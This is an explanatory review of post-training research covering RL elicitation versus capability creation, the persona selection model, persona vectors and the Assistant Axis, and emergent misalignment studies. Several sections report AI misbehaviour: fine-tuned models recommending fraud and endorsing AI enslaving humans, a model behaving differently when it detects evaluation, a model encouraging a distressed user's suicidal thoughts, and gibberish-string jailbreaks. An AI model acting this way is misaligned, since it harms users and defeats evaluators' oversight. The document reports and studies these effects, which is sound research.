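Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base their answer on a standard formula for reinforcement learning. Let p₀(y|x) be the base model's probability of response y to prompt x, q(y|x) the probability after training and R(x, y) the reward. Training often maximises

expected reward − β × KL(q ‖ p₀),

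where the KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and β sets the price of moving. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities required to add up to one, gives log q = log p₀ + R/β + a constant. The best distribution is therefore

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β).

Training tilts the base model's distribution towards high rewards, and each response starts from the probability it already had. For two responses a and b,

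log [q(a)/q(b)] = log [p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β.

Suppose the base model gives a correct solution with a probability of 0.1% and a particular wrong one with a probability of 10%. The wrong one starts out 100 times as likely, so the correct one overtakes it only if its reward is higher by more than β·ln 100, or about 4.6β. If correct solutions earn 1 and wrong ones 0, this happens when β drops below about 0.22. At β = 0.25 the wrong solution is still almost twice as likely as the correct one, but at β = 0.1 the correct one is 220 times as likely. A gradual change in the strength of training can therefore look like a new ability appearing suddenly, even though the base model could already produce the solution.

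A response with zero probability stays at zero however large its reward. This looks like a clean boundary between elicitation and creation, but language models give nearly every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, including proofs that they would not write in a billion years of sampling. Li and Liu therefore define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours within this set more likely, while capability creation changes the set. They distinguish four regimes:

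- Demonstration-covered elicitation: the base model already produces the behaviour readily, and the training data show it clearly. Training makes it dependable. Much of style, formatting and ordinary instruction following belongs here.
- Tail reweighting: the behaviour is rare in a single attempt but turns up among many. A reward or a checker picks out the successes and training makes them common, as in the example above.
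- Barrier-crossing discovery: success requires a series of unlikely steps, and ordinary sampling almost never gets through all of them. Search, rewards for intermediate steps, tools or contact with an environment can carry the model across.
- Unsupported: the base model gives the behaviour no probability and no demonstration contains it, so there is nothing to imitate or reward. The model needs new information or a different kind of training.

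The line between the second and third regimes depends on the budget. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right one time in ten, a complete solution appears about once in ten billion attempts. If training rewarded each correct step, it could raise the ten probabilities separately, and none of them is small.

Supervised tuning can create a capability if the demonstrations come from a stronger model or a long search, and reinforcement learning may only amplify capabilities the model already had. The type of training therefore doesn't determine whether post-training creates a capability or amplifies an existing one.

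Li and Liu's paper is an argument without experiments, and it gives no standard way to measure accessible support. Their formula also describes an ideal that current training often doesn't match. Several of the experiments below omit the KL penalty, so the trained model stays near the base model only because it starts there, receives a limited number of updates and learns from its own attempts.

### The dispute over repeated attempts

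The usual test of whether reinforcement learning has gone beyond the base model is to give both models many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A base model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will probably fail on its first try, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If a trained model solves the same problem every time, training has made the model reliable at something it could already do occasionally. It is better evidence of a new ability if only the trained model solves a problem, even over many attempts.

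Post-training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) while lowering its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time. If post-training raises one rate to 95% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises from 5% to 47.5%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

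*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained models solved more problems. The untrained or less trained versions caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics set, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128.

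A model given many attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models could solve. For 24 of the 25 such problems that the base model solved, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. The same pattern appeared on coding problems, where a program must pass a set of tests and is harder to get right by luck. The researchers also found that the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems.

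Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning they tested makes a model find known solutions more efficiently but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, instead produced a model that beat its base model at every k. Because distillation is a form of supervised tuning, this result supports Li and Liu's point that the source of the training data matters more than the method's name. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer reinforcement learning would also surpass the base model.

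Longer runs soon gave some evidence that reinforcement learning could widen the range of problems a model can solve. The best-known case is ProRL, a 2025 project that greatly extended the training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that ProRL widened this range where the base model had been weak, notably on puzzles made of letters arranged in a grid, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes plateaus on other tasks. *RL Grokking Recipe* also trained a model in stages on a family of synthetic puzzles designed to require unfamiliar strategies, and reached a success rate of 100%. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found gains on more ordinary problems when the model was allowed many attempts at each (large k), though the comparison was with a model that had already had supervised tuning. Other experiments test whether reinforcement learning can teach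 a model to combine skills it already has.

### Evidence from 2026

Some of the newest results still favour elicitation. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training but solved afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. However, these were easy problems, and in another experiment, 2,000 more training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% after a run had seemed to level off, counting correct answers even if they were in the wrong format.

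Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, generated answers by combining a base model with its trained version. They sampled each token from the base model unless the two models disagreed about the most probable next token, in which case they used the trained model's choice. On 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school math competition, the base model solved 10.0% on a single attempt and the trained model 19.3%. The combination solved 18.4%, though only about 4% of its tokens came from the trained model. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered about a third of the gain.

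The base model could therefore write nearly all of a better solution, but it would not have made the decisive choices by itself. Making its most probable responses even more probable was not enough either. When Zhang and colleagues sampled from a sharpened version of the base distribution, the results on AIME were no better overall than those from always taking the most probable token. The reward in the tilted formula also adds information that p₀ lacks about which response is correct. At 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, so the trained model had lost some of the variety that the base model still had.

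A model can also learn to solve new problems while its pass@k falls, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They listed the problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts and followed them through ordinary training. Some became solvable, but the total number of solvable problems still fell because the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

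Chen and colleagues explain this by looking at what training reinforces. The model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, a rough estimate of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1/8. The chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds (pass@256) is then 1 − (7/8)^256, which is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can concentrate the model on one kind of solution. They therefore shifted training towards problems with no successes yet. All eight attempts at such a problem are wrong, so the update can only make those attempts less likely, and a correct solution becomes more likely if it gains some of the probability they lose.

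| Test | Attempts | Base model | Ordinary training (GRPO) | Training focused on unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| MATH-500 | 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 7.4% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The AIME result is less dramatic than it appears, since the gain over the base model is three problems out of 30. Failing all 256 attempts also doesn't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem. A model with a 1-in-500 chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 about 60% of the time. Some of the newly solved problems may therefore be cases of tail reweighting, where training raised the probability of correct answers that the base model could already produce, but too rarely for the test to detect.

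A training method can also outperform ordinary training by preserving more of the base model's abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes most of its method's advantage to problems that the base model could solve but would no longer solve after ordinary training. It recommends reporting such losses alongside the final score.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms cannot learn from a problem when every attempt at it fails. GRPO, for example, scores each attempt relative to the others on the same problem, so it gets no signal if all of them fail equally. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a formal result that a family of such methods cannot progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. Two other projects addressed this by using a teacher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity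 in LLMs* (2026) gave the model guidance on a small number of problems near the edge of its ability until some attempts succeeded and reinforcement learning could continue from there. Pass@256 then improved more consistently than with ordinary training. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) used a similar method and found pass@k gains at every k up to 256. Both methods expanded what the model could do, but the teacher added information that the model's own attempts did not contain, so neither shows what reward alone can achieve.

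Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits common in the data and others rare, and then applied reinforcement learning. This training reduced pass@k when it used the common digits, but when it used the rare ones it raised pass@k until the network began to forget the common ones. Pass@k did not shrink in a network that started from random weights.

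With language models, too, training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mainly improved performance on the easy ones. Hard problems did more to extend the range of problems the model could solve, but long training on them damaged performance on easy ones. On this account, Yue and colleagues saw that range shrink because their base models could already solve much of the mathematics, and training could damage that ability. ProRL's puzzles were mostly beyond its base model, so there was little to forget and the total number of problems it could solve rose.

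## How the model represents the assistant's character

Researchers can measure how post-training affects a skill by counting solved problems, but they need other tests for the Assistant's character. The leading theory is that most of the character also comes from pretraining. On this view, a base model learns to imitate many people, and post-training determines which kind of person the Assistant is.

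### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues named this theory the persona selection model in February 2026 and did not claim that it was original. According to *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026), it builds on an older view of language models as simulators of many characters. Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus proposed versions of that view in 2022, as did Murray Shanahan and colleagues in 2023.

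Predicting a story well requires some representation of what its characters want and know. In the chat format, the Assistant is one more character in a document, and post-training refines the network's representation of the Assistant's personality, beliefs and preferences. This would explain how the Assistant can respond in character to requests it was not trained on. Suppose the training examples show it answering questions about tax and cookery patiently and accurately, as a knowledgeable person who likes helping would. If the network represents the Assistant as that sort of person, it can respond to a new kind of request, such as a beekeeper's request for statistics in a limerick, by drawing on what it learned from the pretraining text about how such people behave.

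Marks and colleagues acknowledge that post-training can teach new skills. No character in the pretraining text knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, for example, so the model has to learn both the format and that the Assistant knows it. In their account, post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants rather than a single fixed character, and the conversation narrows that range further. A prompt containing many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests gives the model strong evidence that this particular assistant complies with everything.

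### Training as evidence about a character

The theory can be written as a mixture. Let c stand for a possible character of the Assistant, x for a prompt and y for a response. Then

P(y | x) = Σ P(c) · P(y | x, c),

where the sum runs over all the characters. Training on a pair (x, y) makes a character more plausible if that character would have been likely to respond to x with y. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

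P(c | x, y) = P(c) · P(y | x, c) / P(y | x).

Suppose there are only two possible characters, and the Assistant is malicious with a probability of 1% and honest with a probability of 99%. In a training example, it hides a security flaw in a user's code. A malicious character would do this with a probability of 0.5 and an honest one with a probability of 0.001. The belief that the Assistant is malicious becomes

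0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.005 / 0.00599 ≈ 83%.

A malicious character is 500 times as likely as an honest one to write the flaw, which outweighs the low starting belief that the assistant is malicious. A malicious character would also do harm in conversations unrelated to code, so the theory predicts emergent misalignment. If the user had asked for the flaw, an honest character might well have written it too, and the belief would hardly have changed. Inoculation prompting is based on this idea.

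This is only a model of training. The actual algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make the training responses more probable, without listing characters or applying Bayes' rule. The theory also predicts the direction of the change better than its size, so its numbers should not be taken literally. A second flaw, treated as independent evidence, would raise the belief in malice to 99.96%, and real training sets contain thousands of examples. Yet models trained on insecure code remain harmless most of the time, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge.

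The result also depends on which characters are considered. A critic objected in the online discussion of the theory that most insecure code comes from careless developers, so the theory could have explained a harmless model just as easily. Adding a careless character to the example illustrates this objection.

| Character | Belief before | Chance of writing the flaw | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
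| Malicious | 1% | 0.5 | 32% |
| Careless | 20% | 0.05 | 63% |
| Careful and honest | 79% | 0.001 | 5% |

Carelessness is now the best explanation, but malice is still far more plausible than it was before the training. Marks and colleagues replied similarly that the relevant comparison is with the same model before it was trained. They added that the flaws in the best-known experiment were too blatant and unprompted to look like ordinary mistakes. It is harder to answer the critic's wider complaint that surprising predictions made in advance would be worth more than explanations of known results.

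### Features and persona vectors

If post-training selects a character from those the base model can already imitate, the network should represent the Assistant using much the same internal mechanisms as it uses for people in stories. Researchers can check this by looking at activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes a token.

One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. Each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. Marks and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on its post-trained version. In a 2024 experiment on a Claude model, Templeton and colleagues found features that were active when people in ordinary text were sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When the researchers switched these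 features on artificially, the Assistant behaved the same way.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotions. Simple classifiers trained on activations detected emotion as accurately in base models as in instruction-tuned ones. This fits the theory but is weak support for it, because representing emotions would help any network predict the text of novels, regardless of how post-training later uses those representations.

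Persona vectors allow a more direct test. The activations at one layer form a list of several thousand numbers, so they can be treated as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues found that traits such as "evil" and sycophancy correspond to directions in this space. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted a vector for each trait in four steps:

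1. They wrote prompts that called for the trait and prompts that called for its opposite.
2. The model generated answers to 20 questions, with five phrasings of each kind of prompt.
3. A second language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded those that scored too low.
4. They averaged the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers and subtracted one average from the other: v = h̄(trait) − h̄(opposite).

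Steering adds the vector to the activations h while the model writes:

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖.

Here μ is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer, and c sets the strength. At c = 0.1, each activation moves towards the trait by a tenth of that length.

Chen and colleagues had prompted instruction-tuned models to adopt each trait. Base models don't reliably follow such instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues described a character called Alex instead and asked, for example, what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. They took vectors from checkpoints throughout the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, about as soon as the model could write coherently enough for the method to work. Steering with the evil vector raised the average evil score in base-model text from 1.6 to about 14 out of 100.

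Vectors from early in pretraining could also steer the post-trained model, so post-training had not replaced these directions with new ones. In post-training, training on demonstrations weakened only the impolite vector, and the evil and sycophantic vectors weakened during preference training. The early vectors were rough versions of those from the end of pretraining, with a cosine similarity that started at about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions would score close to 0.

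The results were less clear in a second model, Apertus 8B, where most of the early evil vectors had almost no effect after post-training. The study also covered only four traits in two fairly small models. It supports the claim that traits come from pretraining, but it doesn't show that a whole character does, because a character combines many traits.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the Assistant with 275 other roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and leviathan, to find how models represent its character as a whole. They asked three models to play each role while answering 240 questions under five prompts. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over the responses in which it had adopted that role.

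In all three models, these averages varied most along a direction running from fantastical or theatrical characters to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was almost at the professional end. The Assistant Axis is calculated more simply, as the Assistant's average activation minus the average over all fully played roles, and it points in much the same direction.

Steering along the axis changed how the models described themselves. When Qwen 3 32B was prompted to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made some models write in a mystical, poetic style.

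Lu and colleagues also steered two base models along the axis as they completed sentences beginning "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the models describe therapists and consultants more often, and people with a religious purpose less often. The axis therefore had a related meaning before post-training, although it seems to have represented helpful human professionals and become associated with AI later. In a second test, the main directions of variation in a base model nearly matched those in its instruction-tuned version. This is weaker evidence, because the base model was processing responses that the tuned version had written.

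A post-trained model can move away from the Assistant's end during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them on whether AI is self-aware. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

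The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Drift therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on movement carried over from earlier turns. Moving away from the Assistant also made harmful answers more likely, though the role mattered too. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

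To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value τ for the activation's component along the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

If v has length one, τ is 5 and the component is 2, the rule adds 3 units of v. If the component is above 5, it adds nothing. In Qwen and Llama, the rule cut harmful responses to prompts that assigned a harmful role by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. So position on the axis is one cause of the behaviour, at least in these models.

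### Learning a character from descriptions and stories

If the Assistant is a character, a model should be able to learn about it from text that contains no examples of its replies. Marks and colleagues describe an early test of this from 2023. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training included no demonstrations of this. Researchers call this out-of-context learning because the model uses a fact from training that the prompt doesn't supply.

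Later experiments have found the same effect in models newer than those of 2023. Hua and colleagues trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program uses) to Python code only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) goes further by using training stories that are entirely about other people. In the main experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the person seeking help becomes insulting and the helper, while still friendly, starts giving subtly harmful advice. Another language model then held ordinary conversations with the fine-tuned model on subjects absent from the stories. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations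 with a rude user and in none with a polite one. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

A second experiment showed the helper's preferences only through body language. For example, a helper's fingers might pause when a colleague mentioned a spreadsheet, but the helper always gave good advice. The researchers then asked the model, Kimi K2.6, to choose between tasks.

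| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over recommending comforting media |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Helper shows no preference | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

Copying phrases cannot explain this, because no one in the stories states a preference. The effect also extended to logic puzzles, which the stories never mentioned, although the stories about disliking spreadsheets had a much weaker effect there.

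The Assistant adopts more habits from characters who resemble it. In one set of stories, when someone tells the characters not to do something, helpful ones start talking about bees and dismissive ones start talking about crows. The Assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%, averaged over versions with the animals swapped. When a prompt made the Assistant dismissive, the preference reversed. In another experiment, the characters differed only in the university named on objects such as mugs and sweatshirts. The Assistant adopted habits from characters linked to elite universities 49.6% of the time and from the others 21.7% of the time, though nobody had trained it to identify with any university.

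These results support the idea that models represent the Assistant and human characters in similar ways, but they fit less well with selection. As *Story Imprinting* points out, a story about two people is not direct evidence of what the Assistant is like, and pretraining text is unlikely to include a character who responds to prohibitions by discussing bees. In the mixture formula, the flawed code changed P(c), the probability that the Assistant is a given character. The stories seem instead to change P(y | x, c), how a helpful character responds, which affects the Assistant because it is a helpful character.

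The researchers suggest that the network's internal state after an insult in a story may resemble its state after an insult in a chat, so that a continuation learned in one setting carries over to the other. This explanation doesn't require any belief about who the Assistant is. In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about humans, so a character's helpful manner may matter more for this resemblance than whether the character is an AI.

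It isn't clear how much of this happens in ordinary training. In most of the experiments, the stories were the Assistant's replies to users who had asked for one. A base model trained directly on the stories showed the same preference for similar characters, but the transfer was much weaker when the stories were mixed with text resembling pretraining data.

### Mistakes and contradictions

Some odd behaviour is easier to explain if the Assistant is based on human characters. For example, a Claude model running a small vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Other behaviour, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", looks unlike any person's.

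Marks and colleagues answer with the example of a fictional character who says that water boils at 50°C. The writer may have made the mistake on purpose or may not have known better, but either way, the line is an attempt to write the character. The line would count against the theory only if it served some other purpose, such as sending a coded message. This is a reasonable explanation of miscounted letters, but it means that a mistake alone can hardly ever refute the theory. A stricter test would be whether the same network answers correctly when it is not writing as the Assistant. If it did, lack of ability could not explain the error.

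Self-contradictions are harder to explain. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network had learned two incompatible things about the Assistant: that it is knowledgeable, and that it says no to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. They compare this to an actor working from inconsistent stage directions. A simpler possibility is that the network had learned to begin such answers with "No", a habit that has little to do with character.

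In another awkward case, strings of near-gibberish make a model comply with harmful requests. One explanation is that the strings cause a fault in the network that distorts its portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting an author drunk would distort the author's portrayal of a character.

The internal evidence may also be biased. Marks and colleagues point out that features reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates. If so, researchers would mostly find features that support the theory. In one comparison, under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, but such features often concern refusals, false information and questions about the model's emotions. These are central to what makes an assistant different from other characters, so even a few new features could matter a great deal.

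### Whether anything else has goals

Even if the Assistant is a character, the network might pursue goals of its own. A popular image for this is the shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. Willison (2025) quotes Colin Fraser's version, in which the user and the shoggoth write a fictional conversation together: "Claude is fake. The Shoggoth is real." The opposite view is that the network has no goals and runs the Assistant the way an operating system runs a program.

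Marks and colleagues also describe a position in between. Suppose a network can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice as a liar, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the network deceives the user although neither character lies. A reader of their essay proposed training a detector on lies that the Assistant tells in character and checking whether it also detects this switching.

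The evidence is mixed on whether the network has goals of its own, separate from the Assistant's. Given the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as part of a computer file, much as a base model might. A network with strong goals of its own would presumably show some sign of them in such text. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's developers also had it continue a user's message about a coin flip, in which heads meant a question about dice and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions even outside the Assistant's turn. The Assistant's preferences may have affected how the model predicts other text, or the network may have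 acquired preferences itself, and this experiment can't show which.

Marks and colleagues expect post-training to reuse characters because this is an easy way to produce the behaviour that developers reward, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. They accept that far more reinforcement learning could weaken this tendency. However, they had not noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when this training grew substantially.

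The essay *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* doubts that the Assistant's character would make artificial superintelligence safe. It describes a simple form of reasoning in which a model proposes an answer, writes "wait", proposes others and picks the best. The Assistant's character can influence which answers the model proposes and which it picks, but the procedure itself isn't part of any character. Reinforcement learning improves the procedure, and could eventually produce abilities that no one in the pretraining text has. The network would then have to extrapolate how a kind assistant with those abilities would behave, and the result might not be what people want.

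*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* questions whether developers can choose a model's character as freely as the theory implies. A model that plays John F. Kennedy soon encounters evidence that it is not Kennedy, such as its own fluency in dozens of languages, while a model that plays an AI assistant finds that users, files and programs behave as expected. The essay also doubts that similar internal representations show that the two roles are equivalent, because a man who believes he is Jesus probably still uses his brain in much the same way as before. A better test would be to train a model to be Kennedy and then give it extensive reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The essay predicts that it would be hard to end up with a model that still believed it was a president in the 1960s. If the model did still believe this, developers would have more freedom to choose characters than the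 essay suggests.

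## How a trait learned in one narrow setting appears in others

According to the persona selection model, post-training shapes a character. If so, training a model on one narrow kind of reply should change its answers on unrelated subjects. Since 2025, researchers have produced this effect deliberately by training models on flawed code, old names for birds and dry answers about economics. OpenAI also produced it by accident in a series of ChatGPT models that kept mentioning goblins.

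### Insecure code

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, on 6,000 programming requests with replies. For example, a user might ask for a function that copies a file and receive code with an undisclosed security flaw.

The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for or what a bored user could do. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), it gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. It recommended fraud in some answers and supported AI enslaving humans in others. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

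The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes two controls. The model showed no misalignment when the researchers paired the same requests with secure code. It also showed none when they kept the insecure replies but had users ask for flawed code for teaching. The effect therefore depended on the assistant slipping flawed code to someone who hadn't asked for it, as the persona selection model predicts.

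The researchers also compared the insecure-code model with a model they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests more often but gave more malicious answers to innocent questions, so a weaker tendency to refuse does not by itself explain its behavior.

In a later experiment, Betley and colleagues trained base models on the insecure code and varied the speaker labels in the conversation. Models trained with the labels "User" and "Assistant" gave misaligned answers about 58% of the time, compared with about 6% for "User_1" and "User_2". Models trained on secure code gave such answers 3% of the time or less with either pair of labels. The name of the speaker who wrote the code therefore made a large difference, even in models with no earlier training as assistants.

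The effect also appears outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, but correct answers to the same questions did not. They also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate replies, which caused misalignment in many of the settings they tried. A reward is only a number and carries far less information than a written example, so the effect is unlikely to depend on the model copying a malicious tone hidden in the demonstrations.

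### Bird names and economics

A harmless trait can spread in the same way. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for the name of a bird species and the assistant gives an obsolete 19th-century name. After three passes through this data, the model behaved in other conversations as if it were the 19th century. It described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said the US has 38 states, which was correct from 1876 to 1889.

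The same researchers trained a model to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia, and it answered as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. They trained another model to name only Israeli dishes, and it gave partisan pro-Israel answers about politics. In that model, features related to Israel in general became more active, but features related to Israeli food did not.

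Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) focused mainly on politics in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They wrote 200 economics questions and had a Claude model answer each one from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers were in academic prose, and the researchers told the model not to mention parties or politicians. They checked that the answers were factually defensible and stayed on economics, then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on the answers from each position.

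The main test used 500 prompts on subjects from criminal justice to holiday planning. A language model scored the political leaning of each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted the original model's average score. They also used prompts designed to provoke extreme views and asked the models to choose a physical direction, such as left or right at a fork in the road.

| Model | Average shift on other political subjects | Extremity on hard-right prompts | Extremity on hard-left prompts | Chose right, clockwise, starboard or east |
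|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | – | 0.09 | 0.11 | 47% |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.19 to the right | 0.28 | 0.31 | 54% |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 to the left | 0.17 | 0.37 | 42% |

The model's answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. The balanced answers used as a control also shifted the model somewhat to the right, so they were not fully neutral. The best comparison is therefore between the left and right versions, which answered identical questions.

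Two details count against a purely political explanation. The right-leaning model became slightly more extreme on the hard-left prompts than on the hard-right ones, so some of the extremity may come from a general loss of restraint. The preference for turning right probably comes from the word "right", since no political outlook implies it. Graham and colleagues note that the choice between east and west did not change.

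They also put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt to test whether it would behave the same way. This reproduced most of the shift on new economics questions. On other subjects, it usually moved the model's answers in the same direction, but by much less, and it rarely produced the extreme answers. Changing the parameters therefore spread the trait further than showing the model examples in its prompt.

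### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case from the training of a commercial product, rather than an experiment in which researchers deliberately chose unusual data. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had noticed some odd metaphors asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

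The numbers seemed harmless until GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase. This time, the staff found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in replies to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, called for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy replies as in other replies.

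The prompt did not mention goblins, so OpenAI looked at the rewards. Among responses that its models had written during reinforcement learning, it compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with others written for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had not intended the reward to favour creature metaphors, which are one way of being playful.

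OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by almost the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The word "goblin" was much rarer without the prompt, so a similar proportional rise meant far fewer extra uses, but across hundreds of millions of conversations people noticed them.

The habit could also spread because developers often reuse a model's outputs as demonstrations for later training. If those demonstrations include a rewarded response that mentions a goblin, the next round of training directly teaches the model to use the word, and the model then produces more such responses. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the demonstrations for GPT-5.5. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

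OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training. Although it never offered the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to its programming tool Codex telling the model to avoid mentioning them.

A model has generalised if a reward given under one prompt changes its replies under another, but it is repeating something it was taught if goblins appear in its ordinary demonstrations. OpenAI did not publish results from a training run without recycled outputs, so we can't tell from its evidence how much each route contributed.

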